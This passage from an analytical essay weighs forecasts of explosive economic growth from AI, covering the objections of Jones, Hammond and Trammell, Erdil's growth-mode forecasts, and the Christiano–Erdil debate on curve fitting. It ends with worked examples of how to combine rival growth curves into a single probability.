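The two effects partly cancel. Davidson's 2% depends on his explanation of past accelerations, and a forecaster who loses confidence in that explanation should be less sure that AI is necessary. The last row overstates the effect of bad ancient data, which would not weaken the modern evidence for idea-based models. A fall of one to seven percentage points seems a fair way to quantify Karnofsky's "some amount weaker".

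The timing of AI's arrival has a larger effect. Raising the first estimate from 45% to 80% would bring the total to 48%. The historical fit would then matter more in absolute terms, because it affects what happens after AI arrives. The changes in the second and fourth rows would lower the total by 9 and 14 points, compared with 5 and 7 at Davidson's original 45%.

### Benjamin Jones's objections

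In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, the economist Benjamin Jones reviewed Davidson's work and judged 30% growth very unlikely. He has no doubt that growth accelerated in the past, and whether it did so smoothly or in a step matters little to him. He objects to measuring the acceleration as a ratio. Growth rose from near zero to about 3%, which might be a tenfold or a hundredfold increase, depending on a poorly known ancient rate. The increase in percentage points is much more certain. It was about three points, whereas going from 3% to 30% would take another twenty-seven.

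Davidson conceded that this made him less inclined to rely on the tenfold comparison. He suggested counting only growth rates that lasted for several doublings of output, which stops anyone from starting at zero and predicting an infinite rate. That seems a reasonable fix, but it still leaves very few cases.

Benjamin Jones also points out that 25 years of 30% growth would make people about a thousand times richer, while Americans today are only about a hundred times richer than someone on the edge of starvation. Davidson replied that some people already consume more than $1 million a year, against a world average of about $10,000. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase, which would take 18 years of 30% growth and require no new kinds of goods. But rich people spend much of their money on other people's time and on well-placed land. Robots might do the work of those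 people, but the supply of well-placed land can't grow a hundredfold.

His main objection is that growth is limited by bottlenecks, the work that people still want and machines do badly. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. Yet farming has fallen from about half of American output to a couple of per cent, because food became cheap and people spent their money on other things. The cost of computing has likewise improved by more than 30% a year without speeding up economic growth.

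Suppose machines take over 90% of all work, and the economy needs the other 10% in fixed proportion to everything else. If everybody moves into the remaining jobs, output can rise tenfold before it stops growing. That allows almost nine years of growth at 30% a year. If machines take over only half of the work, output can only double. A bottleneck can therefore rule out Davidson's decade of explosive growth without preventing a shorter burst.

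People may keep doing some jobs because customers prefer to be served by a person. Samuel Hammond's essay *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) gives the example of baristas, who still have jobs although machines can already pour coffee. Davidson accepts that a few such tasks could hold growth back, but thinks firms might eventually automate or reorganise them.

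### Physical limits, regulation and exact values

More AI researchers can't always make research faster. Benjamin Jones notes that if an AI needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for one. In an interview with Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell criticises the usual growth models for putting no limit on how fast research can go with enough researchers working in parallel. A factory can hire any number of engineers, but they can improve its assembly line only so much in five minutes. But Trammell thinks the models could either overstate or understate how much AI would speed up research, since part of the difficulty is that human minds coordinate slowly, and larger artificial minds might not.

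Governments could also restrict AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this could prevent explosive growth, but only if countries keep cooperating when all of them have strong reasons to defect. Davidson argues that a single country could be enough to get around such restrictions. World growth would rise more slowly than that country's, though. If a country with a quarter of GWP began growing at 40% a year while the rest of the world grew at 3%, world growth would start at about 12% and take seven years to pass 30%.

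Davidson's 25% probability of unforeseen bottlenecks has to cover all of these limits, and he says he did very little research on it. Raising it to 50% would cut his total probability from 28% to 19%, a larger drop than a failed historical fit would plausibly cause.

Hammond's objection is more technical. He considers explosive growth a trivial result of sensitivity to exact parameter values, which is also a problem for theories of steady growth. In the simplest model with machines as workers, output is proportional to capital raised to a power α, and output goes to infinity for any α above 1.

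Erdil and Besiroglu's argument doesn't require α to reach 1, because research adds 0.32 and growth accelerates for any α above 0.68. Even if the sum is less than 1, growth can slow very gradually. With a sum of 0.95 and output initially growing 40% a year, growth would take about 16 years to fall to 30%, by which time output would be about 110 times as large. The exact sum determines whether output heads for infinity, but growth can be explosive for a decade or two even if output doesn't.

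Hammond has a stronger case for doubting that 0.32 would stay the same. That figure describes human researchers working at today's scale, and according to the Foundation for American Innovation essay, it should fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply. If it fell to 0.1, growth would accelerate only if land and other fixed inputs accounted for less than 10% of output.

### AI progress and economic growth in 2026

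Davidson's 2021 estimate of a 45% chance of AI by 2080 now looks low. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the research organisation METR (2026) evaluate public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and find that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

AI is also speeding up the research that produces it. A METR team spent 11 weeks examining the AI company Anthropic and estimated that its models were improving at about twice their earlier pace on well-defined tasks. The team tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the speed-up, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 times when it includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check much of the estimate because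 Anthropic removed most of the evidence that the team found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cites Anthropic's own figure that its model Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from under 1% in February. Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. Cotra, whose framework supplied most of Davidson's estimate, believes Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up progress. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) adds that naively extrapolating compounding progress gives superintelligence within a year.

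The economy shows nothing comparable, and in October the IMF forecast that growth in the advanced economies would slow in 2027. In 2021, Davidson took a similar absence of signs as a reason to doubt explosive growth within about twenty years, but not as a reason to doubt it later.

AI research can speed up while the economy grows at its ordinary rate. Patel, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), says that current models are less productive at work because they lack basic learning abilities. Trammell gives another reason, using the example of someone who has to write an email and then discuss it on a video call. If AI can write the email but can't join the call, it may be quicker for the person to do both. Automating half of a job can therefore have no effect on output until AI can do the rest, when the whole gain arrives at once. If many jobs are like this, weak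 growth today is only modest evidence against a later jump. But the same example suggests that rapid progress on well-defined tasks may overstate how close AI is to replacing workers.

### Erdil's later forecasts

Erdil had argued in the Metaculus essay that the history of growth modes made an early transition unlikely, and in 2025 he still expected a long wait. In Patel's interview *AGI is still 30 years away*, he guessed that AI able to do everything a remote worker does would arrive around 2045. He thought that people underestimate how many different abilities a job requires. Besiroglu, who expected such AI somewhat sooner, thought that AI had gained about one major ability every three years while companies rapidly scaled up computing, and that they could not keep scaling that fast for much longer. Both were still convinced that explosive growth would come.

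In November 2026, Erdil debated Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project. As Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil's median date for full automation is now 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that AI will improve itself so quickly that it surpasses every human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts this above 50%. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by next year. In the 2025 interview, he had said AI was very far from playing a typical new game, and Besiroglu had said it would substantially change his mind if AI finished a game it had never seen.

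Erdil's growth-mode method gives only about a 5% chance of a transition by 2040 if the economy keeps growing at 3.1%. To raise that to 50%, a forecaster needs evidence about AI that is about 20 times as likely if a transition will happen by 2040 as if it won't. When Erdil wrote the Metaculus essay, he did not think the evidence came close to a factor of six.

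## Comparing the curves and combining them into one probability

The chance of explosive growth by 2100 is more than 90% on the original accelerating-growth curve and close to zero on a curve of steady growth. The historical record rules out some crude curves, but nobody has shown that it can be used to choose between the serious ones, so forecasters have no established basis for using one curve's figure and ignoring the rest.

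### What counts as a good fit

In the discussion below Garfinkel's review, Roodman complained that writers on long-run growth rarely explain how they measure fit. Many of them in effect use this model and stop there:

output = curve + error

If the errors can take any value, every curve fits the data perfectly, because the error term accounts for whatever the curve misses. Comparing how well two curves fit therefore requires assumptions about which errors are likely.

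The usual assumption is that the errors are independent and average zero. Roodman illustrates how this can fail with an S-curve for population that levels off in 1950. Population kept rising, so every later error is positive, which would almost never happen if the assumption held.

Roodman's own model fails a test of this kind. He calculates that if the model were right, errors in neighbouring entries would resemble each other this closely only about seven times in a thousand. Still, his test statistic implies that the record since 10,000 BCE is about 25 trillion times as probable under his accelerating model as under steady growth, with each model at its best-fitting settings. That comparison leaves out growth modes, and the choice that matters is between them and acceleration.

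Hanson's growth modes fit the data more closely than a single accelerating curve, with an average error of 1.7% rather than 10%. If his 54 errors were independent draws from a bell curve, the data would be more than 10^40 times as probable with growth modes. A ratio that large is a reason to doubt the assumption. A plague that pushes output below the curve can keep it there for centuries, and the calculation then counts one shock as several separate errors.

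Extra parameters also count against a model. Christiano explains that a model with more adjustable numbers spreads its probability over more possible histories, so any particular version of it starts out less likely. A common rule of thumb, the Bayesian information criterion, penalizes each extra parameter by a factor of √n, where n is the number of observations. Roodman's preferred fit has four parameters and uses 35 observations, while Hanson's fits have eight parameters. On Roodman's data, a model with four more parameters would have to make the record at least 35², or about 1,200, times as probable to come out ahead.

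### Christiano's proposed contest

Christiano and Erdil argued over this in the comments on Erdil's Metaculus essay. Erdil thought the accelerating curve was obviously wrong, and asked how it could explain two centuries of nearly constant growth in income per person in Britain and the United States. Christiano answered that British growth had not been constant. Income per person rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, or about 0.8% a year in the first century and 1.6% in the second. He admitted that an accelerating model would have predicted about a fourfold rise in growth, and that the slowdown since 1960 was a bigger problem for it.

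He then proposed a contest:

1. Erdil chooses the data, which could be for Britain, for Europe or for the world since 1000.
2. Every hundred years, each side fits its model using only the data up to that date.
3. Each side states how probable its model makes every possible level of output a century later.
4. The score is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened, added up over all the centuries.

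Christiano expected growth modes to lose the comparison. In similar exercises he had tried, growth modes needed completely different settings for each population, and settings that fit well up to one date gave bad predictions for the next hundred years. But no supporter of growth modes had written down a version that he could test without hindsight.

Erdil offered a sketch with five parameters instead of eight:

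- one for how many doublings of output a mode lasts on average;
- two for how much faster each new mode is than the one before, and how much this varies;
- one for how much growth varies from year to year within a mode;
- one for how gradual the transitions are.

This is a better candidate than Hanson's fit because it describes how modes arise in general, rather than the particular modes that did arise, as Hanson's parameters do. Someone in 1500 could therefore have used it to make forecasts.

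They also disagreed about the runs of errors in Roodman's model, which underestimates growth after 1820 and overestimates it after 1990. Erdil said that these are the errors a smooth curve would make if growth came in steps. Christiano thought they showed only that good and bad conditions last. If a country's institutions help growth in one century, they will probably still help in the next, and the accelerating model could account for that with one more parameter. He guessed that ten random histories generated by Roodman's model would look about as much like a sequence of growth modes as the real one does.

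Erdil objected that tuning the extra parameter to recent history is dangerous when forecasting the next 50 or 100 years. Davidson's ε, which sets how long a shock to growth lasts, illustrates the danger, because a few decades of data largely determine which value looks right, and the choice can move the forecast by about fifty years.

### British growth before the Industrial Revolution

Christiano's best evidence was a reconstruction of British output. Output grew by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2% a year from then until the early twentieth century. Growth was closer to 1% around 1781, and passed 3% only later in the twentieth century.

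Growth of 0.6% doubles output in a little over a century, whereas other farming societies took more than a thousand years. Christiano asked whether the transition to industry had already happened by 1476. Either it had, long before the factories, or the farming mode could grow ten times as fast as it was supposed to. These figures also show a gradual rise within Britain, which counts against Erdil's argument that the world's transition only looks gradual because industry spread slowly from Britain to other countries.

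Erdil answered that the transition began in the first half of the seventeenth century and lasted until about the end of the Napoleonic Wars. He had based this partly on a sharp break in British income per person in the mid-1600s. When he looked again, he found no such break in total output and thought that the Civil War might have caused the break in income. He conceded that the figures were evidence against growth modes and for a smoother model, such as the accelerating one, and that the picture was less clear than he had believed.

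He did not give up growth modes. He thought a smooth model might well score higher because it describes ordinary centuries well, but he cared about sudden jumps. He suggested scoring the models on a different question: if output took T years to double, how likely is it to grow more than eightfold in the next T years? Output doubled between 2000 and 2019, so the question today is whether growth will average more than about 11.6% a year for the next 19 years.

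Christiano doubted that this would discriminate between the models, since the answer is nearly always no and the record contains at most one yes. Erdil counted two. In Roodman's series, the answer is yes at the entries from 25,000 to 4000 BCE and at most of those from 700 to 1870 CE. It is no at the entries between those two periods and at all entries after 1870. Each group of yes answers depends on a single speed-up, so Erdil's count is right for this series. The earlier group seems to be the one yes that Christiano allowed, though he thought it was based almost entirely on guesses about early populations.

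### A rough trial

Nobody appears to have run the full comparison. Roodman's refits to earlier data provide part of the test for his model, but the corresponding test of the growth-mode model is missing.

As a crude substitute, the next table compares Roodman's curve, without its random shocks and depreciation, with the simple forecast that growth will continue at its average rate over the previous period of about the same length.

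| Forecast from | To | Accelerating curve | Same growth as before | Actual GWP (billion 1990 dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1500 | 1600 | 392 | 395 | 350 |
| 1600 | 1700 | 531 | 447 | 397 |
| 1700 | 1820 | 693 | 462 | 741 |
| 1820 | 1913 | 1,380 | 1,200 | 2,767 |
| 1913 | 2019 | 22,200 | 12,400 | 73,640 |
| 1990 | 2019 | 190,000 | 84,700 | 73,640 |

The accelerating curve is closer for the three forecasts that span the industrial speed-up, and the simple forecast is closer for 1600–1700 and 1990–2019. The curve had an unfair advantage, because Roodman estimated its constants from the whole record, including the outcomes in the table. A proper growth-mode model would do better than the simple forecast in the industrial centuries, since it would give some probability to a transition. Even a fair comparison might not change many minds, because there are so few forecasts that one or two could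 decide the result.

Roodman himself said the data are so bad that it isn't obvious the mathematics adds much to a verbal argument. A forecaster therefore has to give some weight to several curves.

### The probability on each curve

| Curve | Explosive growth by 2100 | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating growth, data from 10,000 BCE | more than 90% | Published range of dates |
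| Accelerating growth, data from 1000 | a little over 50% | Published median date |
| Acceleration restarted from today's growth | a little over 50% | Published median date |
| Tenfold accelerations at random, per doubling | 32% | New calculation |
| Growth modes, exponential lengths | 16% | New calculation with Erdil's method |
| Growth modes, Pareto lengths | 6% | New calculation with Erdil's method |
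| Growth modes, all of similar length | about 80% | New calculation |
| Steady growth, from surveyed economists | well under 1% | Published estimate |
| Linear or slowing growth | practically zero | Follows from the curve |

The published dates and the economists' estimate come from Davidson. The calculations for random accelerations and growth modes assume growth of about 3% a year until something changes. Slower growth would lower most of the results.

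Each of these figures is calculated as if its curve were correct. Roodman notes that his simulations account for the randomness of history and the imprecision of his estimates, but not for uncertainty about the structure of the model. Averaging over several curves is one way to include that uncertainty.

### A worked mixture

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that the accelerating curve describes the rest of the century, a 30% chance that growth modes do, and a 30% chance that growth stays steady. These weights are only for illustration. To keep the arithmetic simple, count explosive growth as certain on the accelerating curve and impossible with steady growth, and give it a 20% chance with growth modes. The total is then

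0.4 × 100% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.3 × 0% = 46%

Now suppose that better data discredit the accelerating curve completely. The other two weights, rescaled so that they add up to one, become 50% each, and the total is

0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%

The result depends heavily on the figure for growth modes.

| Chance with growth modes | Total with the accelerating curve | Total without it |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 42% | 3% |
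| 20% | 46% | 10% |
| 80% | 64% | 40% |
| 90% | 67% | 45% |

Dropping the curve removes most of the forecast at 20%, but leaves about two-thirds of it at 90%, and Karnofsky's "good chance" would be a fair description of what remains. To believe the 90%, a forecaster has to be confident that modes last about eight or nine doublings and that the next one will be fast enough, and two completed human modes are weak evidence for that. Even at 100%, dropping the curve would lower the forecast by 20 percentage points, because half of the curve's weight moves to steady growth.

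Rescaling is itself a choice. It divides the rejected accelerating curve's weight between the other curves in proportion to the weights they already had, but the reason for rejecting that curve may favour one of the others.

| Where the freed 40% goes | Total, growth modes at 20% | Total, growth modes at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Shared in proportion | 10% | 45% |
| Growth modes | 14% | 63% |
| Restarted acceleration, at 55% | 28% | 49% |
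| Random accelerations, at 32% | 19% | 40% |
| Steady growth | 6% | 27% |

If historians showed that growth rose in sudden steps, most of the weight should go to growth modes. If the accelerating curve stopped fitting around 1960, steady growth and restarted acceleration should get more weight. If the ancient data are poor, the estimates for growth modes are unreliable along with the accelerating curve, so random accelerations should get more weight.

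A curve also rarely loses all its weight at once. If new evidence is half as probable under the accelerating curve as under the other two, the accelerating curve's weight falls from 40% to 25%. With a 20% probability of explosive growth under growth modes, the combined probability then falls from 46% to about a third. If the evidence is a tenth as probable under the accelerating curve, the combined probability falls to 16%.

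Roodman thinks disagreement between views often helps a forecaster more than formal averaging does. But averaging has the advantage that the forecaster must state how much of the final probability comes from the disputed curve.

### Mistakes in combining the curves

The curves are rival descriptions of the same future, so their probabilities have to be averaged. The accelerating curve gives a 95% chance of explosive growth, restarted acceleration gives 55%, and growth modes gives 16%. Multiplying the chances that each prediction fails would leave about a 2% chance of no explosive growth, and so a 98% chance that it happens. That calculation would be valid if the predictions were about three independent events, but these models use much of the same history and at most one of them can be right.

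Simple averaging can hide the same mistake. An equally weighted average is 44% across five curves: the three just mentioned, accelerating growth from 1000 onwards (55%), and steady growth (zero). Three of the five are versions of the accelerating curve. If those three together count as one curve, the average drops to 28%. A forecaster should therefore set weights for the broad families first, then divide each family's weight among its versions.

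It is harder to notice when a forecaster chooses a replacement after seeing its result. Growth modes alone give probabilities from 6% to 80%, depending on how long the modes are assumed to last, so a forecaster can pick an assumption that barely changes the original forecast or one that overturns it. It helps to choose an assumption, and the data that would count against it, before calculating what it implies for 2100. Christiano wanted a model written down before the contest for much the same reason.

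Evidence about AI can easily be counted twice. Suppose growth modes give a 20% chance of a transition this century, which is odds of 1 to 4, and progress in AI is four times as likely if a transition is coming as if it isn't. Multiplying the odds by four makes them even, so the chance rises to 50%. If the forecaster had already raised the 20% to 50% because AI looks like the start of a new mode, applying the factor again would give 80%. Davidson's overall estimate of about 30% comes almost entirely from judgements about AI, so averaging it with the historical curves and then adjusting the result for AI would also count that evidence twice. Marking down restarted acceleration because growth is slow today would double count too, since that model already starts from today's growth.

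It is also a mistake to treat a higher average growth rate as a higher probability of explosive growth. A 46% chance of 30% growth and a 54% chance of 3% growth average out at about 15%, a rate that occurs in neither outcome. Adding a 1% chance of 30% growth to a forecast of 3% raises the average to 3.27%, although the chance of explosive growth is only 1%.

### Why a small weight can dominate expected output

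Roodman bases his own outlook on averages of this kind. His model always leaves some chance that output becomes infinite before any given future date, so its expected output, the probability-weighted average over all possible futures, is infinite. Combining a conventional forecast of stagnation with even a tiny weight on this model also gives an infinite expected output, because any fraction of infinity is still infinity.

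The argument holds even if output stays finite. At 3% growth a year, output in 2100 would be 8.9 times what it is now. A single year of doubling every 2.3 weeks, the slowest rate for the next growth mode in Hanson's preferred version, would multiply output about 7 millionfold. A 0.1% chance of such a year raises expected output in 2100 from 8.9 times today's level to about 7,000 times. If value is proportional to output, almost all the expected value comes from that 0.1% chance, even for a forecaster who is 99.9% sure of ordinary growth.

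This is a reason to think carefully about unlikely outcomes, but it doesn't make them more likely. Roodman says that a small weight on his model should raise the perceived odds of extreme outcomes, and it does, by about the size of the weight. Cutting the weight from 40% to 0.4% reduces the probability a hundredfold but leaves expected output infinite, so expected output can't show whether a forecast has survived a change of curve.

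The conclusion also depends on valuing output in proportion to its quantity. If each doubling were worth the same, as economists often assume for income, the 0.1% chance would add only about 0.02 doublings to the 3.2 that ordinary growth would bring by 2100. Roodman thinks an unstable economy could collapse as well as explode, but expected output gives little weight to collapse because output can't fall below zero. A 10% chance of total collapse would lower expected output by only a tenth, from about 7,000 times today's level to 6,300.
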